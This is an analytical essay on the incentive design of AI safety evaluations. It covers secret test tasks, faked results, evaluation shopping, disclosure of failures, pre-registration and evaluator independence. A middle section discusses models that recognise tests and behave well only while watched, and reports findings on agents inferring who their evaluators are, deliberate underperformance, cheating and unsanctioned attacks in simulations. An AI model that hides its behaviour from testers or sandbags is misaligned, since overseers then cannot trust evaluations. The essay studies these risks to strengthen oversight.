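A developer that knows which tasks an evaluator will use can improve its model on those and neglect everything else, even if it never sees the exact questions. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard ask whether an evaluator can prevent this by keeping its tasks private. Their paper is about how broadly developers train their models, not about certification.

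In this model, society cares about many tasks, some more than others. The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks, and the developer may know more of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score the results. The developer then trains its AI system to maximize its expected score, and the evaluator runs the test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator doesn't know every task, the developer's model falls short of the best one for society in some cases. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that every incomplete list does harm.

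If the evaluator keeps its list private and scores the model on one task drawn at random, the developer does best to train for every task it thinks might be on the list. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer cannot rule them out.

Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is then at most

4B × TV(µ, π).

Here µ is the weight society gives to each task, and π is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test. TV, the total variation distance between them, is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they do not overlap. B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. The loss can never exceed B, so the theorem's bound is informative only if the distance is below one quarter (own calculation). The developer's beliefs must therefore be roughly right, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs are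 not always measurable.

Secrecy also becomes less effective as the evaluator repeats the test. Suppose a system could cause harm in ten ways, and the evaluator can test for only six. A developer that thinks all ten are equally likely to be tested will work on all ten. But each round reveals a task, and tasks for the other four never appear. If all ten were equally likely, there would be only a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing none of those four in ten rounds (own calculation), so the developer will soon suspect that it can ignore them.

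The bound on the loss for a repeated test is 4B × m ÷ (m + N), where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number that exist. If there are 400 tasks, the bound gives no guarantee once the developer has seen 134 of them (own calculation). The evaluator can reveal tasks more slowly by using fewer per round, but this makes the scores noisier.

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding and filling its own gaps, for example by following up users' reports of failures. They also give a formula for the number of tasks per round that best balances noise against leakage. With 400 tasks, scores that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and an evaluator that replaces a tenth of its test distribution each round, the formula gives three or four tasks. The score would then have a standard error of 25 to 29 percentage points (own calculation). An observer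 could learn very little from such a test about the model being tested, even if the test gave the developer good incentives over the years.

They also simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The evaluator knew about only four of the eight skills the tasks required. Over 200 rounds, the loss from leakage kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its gaps, but rose and then fell if it did. The losses were small, at most about 0.006 on a scale where models scored roughly 0.25 to 0.55, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

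### When a developer can fake the result

In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer actually improves on the tasks it trains for. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) instead studies tests that people can cheat, such as emissions tests on cars whose software detects the test and cuts pollution while it lasts. Cheating costs more the further the faked result is from the truth.

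Suppose a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, and the observer wants to approve only systems at 0 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and faking each extra unit of safety costs γ. If γ is 1 and the pass mark is 0, developers of systems between −1 and 0 will cheat, so a third of unsafe systems will pass.

The evaluator can stop this by raising the pass mark to 1. An unsafe system would then need more than one unit of faking, and approval isn't worth that much to its developer. Developers of safe systems between 0 and 1 still find it worthwhile to fake the difference, so every safe system passes and every unsafe one fails. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because the observer benefits when developers of safe systems exaggerate.

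When faking is easier, even the highest pass mark does not deter every developer of an unsafe system from trying it. The evaluator then does best to give some unsafe systems a small chance of passing honestly, so that their developers gain nothing by cheating. When faking is very easy, the evaluator must also fail many safe systems, because if safe systems passed reliably, developers of unsafe ones would fake their results to pass too.

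| Cost of faking (γ) | Pass mark | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 100% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 40% | 6.7% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% | 0.80 | 0.39 |

*Own calculation from Perez-Richet and Skreta's model: prior 0.4, cost proportional to the amount of faking.*

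These results qualify the claim that toughness is the wrong thing to adjust. If the inaccuracy comes from cheating and cheating is costly, a higher pass mark makes the evaluation more accurate. If cheating costs almost nothing, hardly anyone passes, and a fail barely changes the observer's prior of 0.4. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when cheating has no cost, the observer can learn nothing from the evaluation unless the evaluator can detect the cheating.

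AI developers can probably train easily on the type of task in a published benchmark, but deceiving an evaluator who can inspect the company's internal records would be harder.

Theorists disagree about the value of private, random tests, which might make cheating harder. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), which also studies people who can influence their own results, finds that randomising does not help. In Truong and colleagues' model, the benefit comes from the developer's uncertainty about how much the evaluator knows.

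Testing harder can even defeat its own purpose. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and can test for good work, bad work or both. Bad workers can imitate good ones with effort. If the tests are too informative, imitation becomes worthwhile, and the employer can no longer tell the workers apart. The employer therefore has to test gently and wait. Employers who do this eventually make the right decision, but those who find waiting too burdensome decide at once and risk a mistake. For an AI system, the closest equivalent would be a limited release that widens over several months.

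### Models that recognise a test

An apparently strong safety argument can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives an example. A company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. It assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time, including during tests, and runs 1,000 tests. On these assumptions, if the assistant passes them all, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000.

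But suppose one misaligned assistant in ten would recognise the tests and behave well throughout. The probability of misalignment after 1,000 passes is then about 1 in 11, and a million more passes would leave it there (own calculation). To lower it further, the company needs better tests or another kind of evidence.

Recent work suggests that models have some of the abilities they would need to recognize a safety evaluation and deliberately underperform to pass it. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research. AISI has also found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). An evaluator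 can no longer assume that models couldn't use these abilities unprompted to pass a safety evaluation, though neither finding shows that they do.

### What a weak evaluation is still good for

An evaluation that is too weak to support an endorsement may still give a useful warning. Suppose a search finds a dangerous capability in only one of every ten systems that have it, but never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing raises the probability that a system is safe from 0.5 to 0.53, while finding the capability lowers it to zero (own calculation).

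One such warning came in September 2026, when AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A customer can act on that result without believing that AISI's tests would have caught every other problem. The warning is not conclusive, because a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do in real use.

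Weak evidence is also better than a developer's word. If every developer would call its system safe, the claim carries no information, whereas evidence that is right 55 per cent of the time carries a little. An observer who knows how weak the evidence is, and updates correctly, can't expect to make worse decisions by having it.

Observers who overestimate how reliable the evidence is can do worse than they would with no evaluation. Suppose an observer who endorses a system only if its probability of being safe is at least 0.8 sees a pass in the toughest evaluation. The observer thinks each piece of evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, calculates a 0.845 probability that the system is safe, and endorses it. If each piece is really right only 55 per cent of the time, the true probability is 0.599. This observer gains 1 from endorsing a safe system and loses 4 from endorsing an unsafe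 one, and so loses an average of 0.25 for every system evaluated. Without an evaluation, the observer would have endorsed none of them and lost nothing (own calculation).

The case against treating an evaluation as an endorsement is strongest when observers cannot judge the evaluation's accuracy themselves. A developer can still publish what the evaluator tested, the test conditions and the results without presenting the evaluation as proof that its system is safe.

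## Whether failed evaluations become public

The calculations so far assume that observers see every result. But a developer may be able to hide a failure, try another evaluator, and publish the first pass it gets. This is called evaluation shopping, and it makes a published pass weaker evidence of safety.

### A pass after hidden attempts

This example uses the three evaluations from the first table, with a prior of 0.5 and evidence that is right with probability 0.7. The developer can make up to three independent attempts, stops at the first pass, and never mentions the failures. A published pass then shows only that the system passed at least once in three tries.

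A safe system fails the toughest evaluation three times in a row with probability 0.51³, or 0.133. For an unsafe system the probability is 0.91³, or 0.754. So 87 per cent of safe systems and 25 per cent of unsafe ones pass at least once in three attempts, which gives their developers a pass to publish. The posterior probability that a system with a published pass is safe is 0.867 ÷ (0.867 + 0.246), or 0.78.

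| Evaluation | Safe systems that get a pass | Unsafe systems that get a pass | Probability of safety, one attempt | Probability of safety, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toughest | 87% | 25% | 0.845 | 0.78 |
| Neutral | 97% | 66% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Easiest | 99.9% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.53 |

*Own calculation: prior 0.5, evidence right with probability 0.7, only a pass published.*

Passing a tough evaluation loses less of its value as evidence when developers can shop around for a pass. A pass in the toughest evaluation then raises the probability that a system is safe by about four fifths as much as it would if the developer had only one attempt. For the easiest evaluation, the figure is about a fifth. Nearly every safe system passes the easiest evaluation on the first try, so extra attempts mostly help unsafe ones.

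No evaluation stays informative under unlimited hidden attempts. With ten attempts, the posterior after a pass in the toughest evaluation falls to 0.62, and an observer learns almost nothing from a pass in the other two. The toughest evaluation's advantage is also only proportional. If the prior is 0.1, hidden attempts lower the posterior after a pass from 0.38 to 0.28, a bigger drop than for the easiest evaluation, where the posterior was lower to begin with (own calculations).

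However, a developer may not be able to make ten attempts. An unsafe developer needs two attempts on average to pass the easiest evaluation and eleven to pass the toughest (own calculation). If each attempt takes weeks and few outside bodies can do the work, a tougher evaluation makes shopping for a pass slower and harder as well as less rewarding. The attempts also have to be independent, because a second evaluator who makes the same mistakes as the first gives the developer little new chance of a pass.

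The observer in the earlier example gains 1 from endorsing a safe system and loses 4 from endorsing an unsafe one, and so needs a posterior of 0.8 to endorse. If it does not suspect shopping, it endorses any system that passes the toughest evaluation and loses an average of 0.06 per system evaluated. The same policy would have gained 0.065 if the developer had made only one attempt (own calculation). An observer who suspects shopping calculates a posterior of only 0.78 and declines to endorse. This protects the observer, but a developer who passed at the first attempt loses an endorsement it deserved, because it cannot prove that it tried only once.

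Suspicion of repeated attempts also undermines the mildly tough evaluation that served safe developers best in Gill and Sgroi's sequential model. Without that suspicion, a pass outweighs an observer's bad private signal. If observers suspect three attempts, a system with a pass and a bad signal has only about a 0.39 probability of being safe. To persuade those observers, the evaluator would have to fail about 85 per cent of the systems with mixed evidence, instead of just over half (own calculation).

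### Why complex products invite shopping

Shopping for an evaluator helps only if evaluators disagree. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this using credit ratings. Every rating agency gives an honest, unbiased estimate of an asset's value. The issuer sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable before auctioning the asset. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes the buyers in this model as naive, since they do not allow for the ratings they never saw.

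When an asset is simple, the agencies' ratings are close together and the issuer gains little by choosing among them. When it is complex, the ratings differ more, and the highest is likely to be well above the asset's true quality. Suppose a system deserves a score of 50 and three honest evaluators, none of them lenient, measure it with independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest score averages 51.7. If the standard deviation is 15, it averages 62.7, and with six evaluators it averages 69 (own calculation).

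Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among rating agencies worsens the bias in ratings. If investors commissioned the ratings, the bias would shrink, but the market for information could collapse, presumably because an investor who pays for a rating cannot easily stop others from using it. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds shopping strongest among complex corporate bonds.

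AI models are complex in the relevant sense. METR got three very different time horizons from one set of runs, and evaluators who each adopted a different scoring rule would disagree at least as much. OpenAI says it wants to support a diverse group of qualified assessors. Having more assessors gives observers a better picture if all the results are published, but a developer that can choose which results to publish gets more chances of a good one.

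Selective disclosure does harm even when observers expect it. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015), investors allow for selective disclosure when they set prices, but the ratings they see are less informative, and some investment goes to the wrong projects. This happens because investors are unsure whether hidden ratings exist. When the market knows that an issuer has obtained a rating, the issuer has to disclose it, because investors would otherwise assume the worst.

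### Which evaluation a developer picks when it may stay silent

A developer without a passing result can stay silent, and observers then have to infer why. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller who knows no more about its product than buyers do. The seller privately picks one test from a set. Any test may fail to produce a verifiable result, and a seller who gets a bad result can pretend the test produced none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result. They then pay what they expect the product to be worth.

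The seller picks the test that would lead buyers to value the system least if they knew which test it was and saw no result. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle. For example, suppose a safe system is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0, and one evaluation in five ends without a usable result, for instance because the evaluator ran out of time.

| Evaluation | Price after a published pass | Price after silence |
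|---|---|---|
| Toughest | 0.845 | 0.396 |
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.367 |
| Easiest | 0.641 | 0.315 |

*Own calculation from DeMarzo and colleagues' model: prior 0.5, evidence right with probability 0.7.*

Suppose buyers expect the developer to take the toughest evaluation, and so pay 0.396 when it reports no result. A developer that takes this evaluation earns 0.5 on average. A developer that secretly takes the easiest one passes 57 per cent of the time and sells at 0.641. Otherwise it stays silent and gets 0.396, because buyers assume it failed the toughest evaluation. It earns 0.535 on average, so developers switch to the easiest evaluation. Once buyers expect this, they pay only 0.315 after silence, which brings the average back to 0.5, and no developer gains by switching again (own calculation).

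When developers can hide both their failures and their choice of evaluation, they end up with the easiest evaluation and earn, on average, no more than they would if no evaluation existed. They may even pay for the evaluation, because a developer who skipped it would have to sell at the price buyers offer when they see no result.

The model predicts that evaluations will have some value. Other things equal, the seller prefers a test that is more accurate and more likely to produce a result, because both qualities make reporting no result look worse. But the seller has no reason to provide detail about how good a passing product is.

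DeMarzo and colleagues show that a regulator can improve on the developer's choice by setting a minimum pass mark. The developer prefers a pass mark equal to the price after silence. The most informative one is higher, halfway between the price after silence and the price after a pass. In the example, the toughest evaluation reduces the average squared gap between price and true value by 38 per cent more than the easiest does (own calculation). Buyers learn less from a failure on an easy evaluation than from a pass on a tough one, because they see the pass but cannot tell a developer who failed from one who got no result.

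If the seller already has some private information, the model becomes more like Gill and Sgroi's. DeMarzo and colleagues sketch a case in which two kinds of seller choose different tests. The seller with bad news follows the minimum principle, while the seller with good news picks a test just hard enough to keep the other from choosing it too.

How much silence lowers a product's price depends on how many developers have an innocent reason for it. In one of DeMarzo and colleagues' examples, where only 2 per cent of tests end without a result, a product with a prior of 0.5 sells for 0.19 after silence. If half of all evaluations ended without a result, the product of a developer who took the easiest evaluation above and stayed silent would still sell for 0.42 (own calculation). Outside evaluation of AI models is mostly voluntary, so observers often cannot tell a hidden failure from an evaluation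 that never happened, and a developer loses little by hiding one.

The model allows each seller only one test. DeMarzo and colleagues do not address what happens when a seller can take several tests and disclose only some of them, as in the three-attempt example.

### Would developers be better off if rejections were public?

Farhi and colleagues find that developers as a group can be better off if none of them is allowed to hide a failed evaluation, even though a developer that fails will want to hide the result.

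In their model, a product's quality is high, low or abysmal, and the seller does not know which. A strict certifier passes only high quality, while a lenient one also passes low quality but not abysmal. Neither makes mistakes, so a seller gains nothing by applying to the same kind of certifier twice. But a seller rejected by a strict certifier can apply to a lenient one after a delay. Buyers will not consider a product without a certificate.

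Suppose, ignoring the abysmal products, that high quality is worth 1 to buyers and low quality 0.4, that the two are equally likely, and that a delay costs a seller a tenth of its revenue. If every seller went straight to a lenient certifier, buyers would pay 0.7. When rejections are secret, a single seller can do better by trying a strict certifier first. Half the time it sells at 1, and otherwise it sells at 0.7 after a delay, for an average of 0.815.

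Every seller reasons this way, so every product with a lenient certificate has failed a strict one. Buyers realise this and pay only 0.4 for such a product, so hiding the rejection doesn't protect the seller. Sellers earn 0.68 on average. If rejections were public, trying a strict certifier first would be worth 0.68 whatever other sellers did, so sellers would go straight to a lenient certifier and earn 0.70 (own calculation).

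A rule that makes rejections public therefore never hurts sellers as a group in this model, and sometimes helps them. Its effect on buyers is ambiguous. In the example, buyers learn exactly which products are good when rejections are secret, but when rejections are public, sellers choose an evaluation that does not separate high quality from low. Farhi and colleagues note that the case for making rejections public would be stronger with naive buyers, who would keep paying 0.7 for products worth 0.4.

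Publishing failed evaluations can also weaken the incentive to make a better product. In a model by Farhi and colleagues where sellers can invest in quality, those who aim for a strict certificate invest more, because high quality then earns a higher price. A disclosure rule that sends them to lenient certifiers removes that reward. A regulator who makes failures public should therefore also consider a minimum pass mark, so that developers don't respond by avoiding hard evaluations.

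These results only partly apply to AI. In the model, every certifier always detects abysmal quality, and the sellers' investment does not affect how often abysmal quality occurs. The abysmal case matters most for an AI system, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that any evaluator can reliably detect it. When evaluators make mistakes, a hidden rejection may be the only warning that a system is dangerous.

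Certifiers will not publish rejections voluntarily. In the example, the only strict certifier could charge up to 0.115 per applicant if it kept rejections secret, but it would have no customers if it published them (own calculation). Farhi and colleagues find that competing strict certifiers would not agree to publish rejections either, because doing so would make them less attractive as a group.

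They attribute the secrecy to sellers choosing the certifier. Openness is more common where buyers choose, as colleges do with entrance exams, but it can decline there too. In 2009 the College Board began letting American students choose which SAT scores colleges saw, and critics asked whether it was responding to the rival ACT, which had long allowed this.

### Who may publish the results of an AI evaluation

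AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, so these models predict that failures will stay private unless a rule or contract requires otherwise. The contracts give developers considerable control over what evaluators disclose. Under terms OpenAI described in November 2025, outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

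OpenAI also published excerpts from its agreements. An assessor may use its findings for non-commercial research and education, but it needs OpenAI's advance permission to reveal confidential information and must submit any publication or disclosure to OpenAI beforehand "for review and approval in writing". Confidential information includes the output of any model that is not public on the planned publication date, and anything the assessor discovered by using such a model.

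This confidentiality covers the results observers would most like to see. If a developer abandons a model after a bad evaluation, the model never becomes public, so the findings stay confidential. Findings about versions without safeguards also stay confidential, since developers do not normally release those versions. In another excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years except for trade secrets, but by then the evaluation is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy a current model.

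A review before publication has legitimate purposes, because a report on how a model helped plan a biological attack could itself be dangerous, and evaluators do make factual errors. However, the excerpts do not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval or set a deadline for its answer. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results, but it decides whether to allow publication after seeing them.

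OpenAI has approved publication many times. It cites reports on GPT-5 by METR and Irregular, and on the earlier model o1 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It also summarises outside evaluations in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others.

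Some published findings are unflattering, including METR's on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio's on the same model's skill at evading DNA screening, so OpenAI does not suppress every bad result. But outsiders cannot tell from the published reports how many unpublished ones exist. OpenAI says it "regularly" makes assessments public, which is weaker than a promise to list them all.

No general industry rule requires developers to publish failed evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum considers comprehensive reporting of results part of a rigorous assessment, but it also asks assessors to follow their confidentiality agreements. Its 2025 report does not require developers to publish an assessment or disclose that one took place, and it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work. The Illinois act requires developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they could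 comply with a general description that omits the outcome of each evaluation. Evaluators who work inside developers have separate publication terms.

### Registering evaluations in advance

An AI registry could work like the registration that medical journals require for clinical trials. Before getting access to a model, the evaluator would record the model version, the claim under test, the pass mark, the effort limits, and a reporting deadline. The evaluator would also record how it will score doubtful runs. That rule would have determined in advance which of METR's three time horizons counted.

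Even a list of evaluations without results would make failures hard to hide. If the list shows three attempts and the developer publishes one pass, observers can infer two fails. The probability of safety is then 0.63 for the toughest evaluation, 0.30 for the neutral one and 0.06 for the easiest (own calculation, with the same prior and evidence as before). One pass and two fails in an easy evaluation is strong evidence against safety, so a developer would think carefully before trying again. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe the same effect, in which an issuer has to disclose whatever the market knows it has.

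Developers could still rehearse in private, but this is not always harmful. If a developer first runs its own independent version of the toughest evaluation and applies only if its system passes, a pass in the official evaluation raises the probability of safety to 0.97, because unsafe systems rarely pass both (own calculation). Rehearsal is harmful when the developer uses it to train the system on the test or to find an evaluator who will miss the problem.

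A developer that fails an evaluation, fixes the fault and passes a second one has used evaluation as intended. Observers should not treat it like a developer that resubmitted the same system to a different evaluator, so a registry would need to record what changed between attempts. Without that record, developers might avoid early evaluation, when faults are easiest to fix.

Evaluations are also harder to plan in advance than clinical trials. A trial measures a fixed outcome, but a good evaluator may build new tests after seeing what a model can do. A developer could also use a detailed public plan to train its model for the tests. The evaluator could instead deposit a sealed plan, open it when the results are published, and mark any later additions. Where no plan is possible, the evaluator could still register that the evaluation is happening and when it will report.

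Registration works in medicine because researchers need to publish in journals, and journals can reject unregistered trials. Evaluators who depend on developers for access cannot demand registration in the same way, and confidentiality clauses may prevent them from announcing an evaluation. Regulators, insurers and large customers have more leverage. They could refuse to accept a passing result unless the evaluator had registered the evaluation before it began, and a developer that wanted their endorsement would have to allow registration.

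## How an evaluator's lack of independence changes the best difficulty

A registry would show observers which evaluations took place, but not whether the evaluators reported honestly. If a developer can pay or pressure an evaluator into giving a pass, a pass may be worthless. Credibility, written χ (chi), is the probability that the published result is the evaluator's honest one. With probability 1 − χ, the developer gets a pass regardless of the evidence.

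Consider again the developer who can design any evaluation and faces observers with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. With an honest evaluator, it does best to pass every safe system and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. What matters to observers is how often unsafe systems actually get a pass, whether by the evaluator's honest mistake or by the developer's influence. If the evaluation's own false-pass rate is f, then

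actual false-pass rate = χ × f + (1 − χ).

The actual rate can still be at most 3/7, so f can be at most 1 − 4 ÷ (7χ). As credibility falls, the evaluation must become stricter to offset the passes that the developer obtains by influence.

| Credibility χ | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.96 | 40.5% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 36.5% | 4.8% | none persuades |
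| 0.8 | 28.6% | none persuades | none persuades |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | none persuades | none persuades |
| 0.5 | none persuades | none persuades | none persuades |

*Highest false-pass rate the evaluation may have if a pass is still to persuade. Own calculation: prior 0.3, every safe system passes.*

In the first column, the developer loses nothing until χ falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. Until then, 60 per cent of systems pass (the prior divided by the threshold), and half of those are unsafe. Below 4/7, influence alone passes too many unsafe systems, so even a perfect evaluation persuades nobody and endorsements drop from 60 per cent to zero.

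Stricter observers need a more independent evaluator. With p for the prior and t for the threshold, the lowest credibility at which any evaluation can persuade is

1 − p(1 − t) ÷ ((1 − p)t).

For a threshold of 0.9, this is about 0.95 (own calculation). An evaluator who gives in to the developer one time in ten could therefore still persuade the lenient customer, but never the strict regulator.

### How much toughness can replace independence

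Few evaluators can choose their false-pass rate this freely. In the example with two pieces of evidence, each right with probability 0.7, the evaluator can only decide how often to pass mixed evidence, φ. Allowing for influence, the pass rates are

P(pass | safe) = χ(0.49 + 0.42φ) + 1 − χ
P(pass | unsafe) = χ(0.09 + 0.42φ) + 1 − χ.

Suppose, as in Gill and Sgroi's sequential model, that the prior is 0.5 and a customer has had a bad experience that is right with probability 0.7. A pass outweighs the bad experience only if it lifts the probability of safety above 0.7, which means that safe systems must pass more than 7/3 times as often as unsafe ones. Rearranging gives

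φ < (4.84χ − 4) ÷ (1.68χ).

| Credibility χ | Mildest evaluation whose pass outweighs a bad signal | Chance that a safe system wins the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ just under 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | φ just under 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | φ just under 0.235 | 0.89 |
| 0.85 | φ just under 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.70 |

*Own calculation: one observer, prior 0.5, signals and evidence right with probability 0.7.*

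A tougher evaluator can make up for a small loss of independence but not for a large one. At a credibility of 0.9, the developer needs an evaluator who fails more than three quarters of the systems with mixed evidence, instead of just over half. Below about 0.83, even an endorsement from the toughest evaluator, who fails all such systems, can't outweigh one bad experience, and the developer's chance falls back to 0.70, the same as without an evaluation.

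A loss of credibility weakens a pass most in the toughest evaluation. When credibility, χ, falls from 1 to 0.9, the probability that a system is safe after a pass drops from 0.845 to 0.749 in the toughest evaluation, but only from 0.641 to 0.622 in the easiest (own calculation). Unsafe systems so rarely pass the toughest evaluation honestly that a few improper passes outnumber the honest ones. Evaluation shopping had the opposite pattern, because a developer that shops still has to pass the evaluation honestly, while a developer with influence can bypass it. Even so, a pass in the toughest evaluation remains the strongest evidence of safety of the three at any given level of credibility above zero.

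Accuracy is a better substitute for independence than toughness is. If each piece of evidence were right with probability 0.9, the toughest evaluation could outweigh the bad experience down to a credibility of 0.63, compared with 0.83 before. Perfect evidence would bring the minimum down to 0.57. No evidence can do better, because the probability of safety after a pass can never exceed

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − χ)),

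which is 0.91 for a prior of 0.5 and a credibility of 0.9 (own calculations).

A developer may therefore have to choose between a more knowledgeable evaluator and a more independent one. With neutral evaluations and a prior of 0.5, a pass from an evaluator whose evidence is right with probability 0.9 is more convincing than one from a fully independent evaluator whose evidence is right with probability 0.7, as long as the first evaluator's credibility is above two thirds (own calculation). Migrow, Park and Squintani's *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2025) describes a similar choice for political leaders, between an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. If the leader starts by consulting both and the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful.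 The leader replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further.

### Why persuasion collapses suddenly

The sudden drops in both calculations are examples of a general result. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's model by allowing the sender to influence the report. The sender publicly commissions a report and specifies how it will work. With probability χ, the institution carries it out as announced. Otherwise the sender learns the truth and chooses the message. The receiver sees the message but not whether the sender chose it. At χ = 1 this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, and at χ = 0 the report is no more credible than the sender's own claim.

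The paper's main example has three possible decisions instead of two. A head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 0.75, a small one (1) if the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, and none if it is below 0.25.

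With a fully independent bank, the leader chooses a report that is right three times in four. The investment is large after a favourable report and small after an unfavourable one, and averages 1.5. The firm gains nothing from the report, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation.

If the bank's credibility is only two thirds, the same report no longer leads to a large investment, and the leader does best to commission a perfectly accurate one. Suppose 60 economies are good and 60 are bad. All 60 good ones get a favourable report, and the leader's influence gets 20 of the bad ones a favourable report too. Of the 80 favourable reports, 60 are true, which is exactly the 75 per cent the firm requires. If credibility falls any further, the share drops below 75 per cent and no report can lead to a large investment.

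| Credibility χ | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

*From Lipnowski and colleagues' example; the firm's profit at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 is an own calculation.*

The firm gains as the bank's trustworthiness falls from three quarters to two thirds. The leader responds to the firm's suspicion by commissioning a more informative report, and the extra information helps the firm more than the occasional false report harms it. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "productive mistrust".

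The firm could be a hospital that can use an AI developer's system freely, use it under supervision, or refuse it. An evaluator with full credibility might describe an unsafe system vaguely enough for the hospital to use it under supervision. If the hospital doubts the evaluator, the developer may have to accept an evaluation that sometimes plainly shows a system is unsafe, because otherwise the hospital would not believe the favourable results.

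Observers gain from lower credibility only if the developer has an intermediate result to hide. In the yes/no example at the start of the section, every system that fails is unsafe, so the developer has no more bad news to release when observers become suspicious. Lipnowski and colleagues show that observers need not gain from lower credibility in such cases, and in both calculations above they gain nothing at any level of χ. An observer that itself sets the difficulty can only lose from lower credibility. If it gains 1 from endorsing a safe system and loses 1 from endorsing an unsafe one, the value of the toughest evaluation falls from 0.242 to 0.218 when χ falls from 1 to 0.9 (own calculation).

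In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the developer never gains from a fall in credibility, χ, though it may lose nothing over some range. They prove that the sender's payoff collapses suddenly for some prior and some level of χ whenever the sender would fail to get its preferred decision in at least one state if the truth were known. A developer that wants an endorsement even for an unsafe system meets that condition. They also prove that the collapse almost never happens right at full credibility, so a tiny doubt about an evaluator's independence seldom causes one. The exception is an observer who endorses only when certain, since any doubt then rules out endorsement.

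This reassurance assumes that, where several outcomes are possible, the sender can steer the receiver towards the sender's preferred one. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, calls this assumption doubtful once the sender's credibility has suffered. It finds that the reassurance holds without the assumption exactly when a fully credible sender would not need the assumption either. In the yes/no example, the developer can protect itself by making a pass slightly more convincing than necessary.

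Credibility may also be lower when the system is unsafe, because a developer has no reason to pressure an evaluator who is about to pass its system anyway. If an evaluator gives in to pressure in 4 cases out of 100, and those cases are spread evenly across safe and unsafe systems, its credibility of 0.96 is just enough for the observer with a threshold of 0.9. But if all four cases are among the 70 unsafe systems, influence alone passes 5.7 per cent of them. That is above the 4.8 per cent limit, so no evaluation can persuade that observer (own calculation). In the 2019 version of their paper, Lipnowski and colleagues find that a sender addressing the public especially wants its report to be immune to influence in bad states. A developer should therefore care most that the evaluator is visibly protected when the result is bad.

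### What a friendly evaluator's rejection is worth

A developer's influence over the evaluator makes a pass weaker evidence of safety but doesn't change the evidence from a fail. An evaluator under the developer's control never fails the system, so every fail comes from an honest evaluation. In Bayes' rule, the evaluator's credibility, χ, multiplies the chance of failing for both safe and unsafe systems, so it cancels out. Failing the toughest evaluation lowers the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.359 whether χ is 1 or 0.5.

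A friendly evaluator's fail can be even stronger evidence if the friendliness consists of leniency. The political scientist Randall Calvert made the general argument in 1985, using a model of a decision maker who relies on imperfect advice. He showed that, in some reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker should practise "selective exposure", listening to advisers who lean the same way. This holds even if biased advice is no cheaper than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains why this matters in foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the dangers of a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

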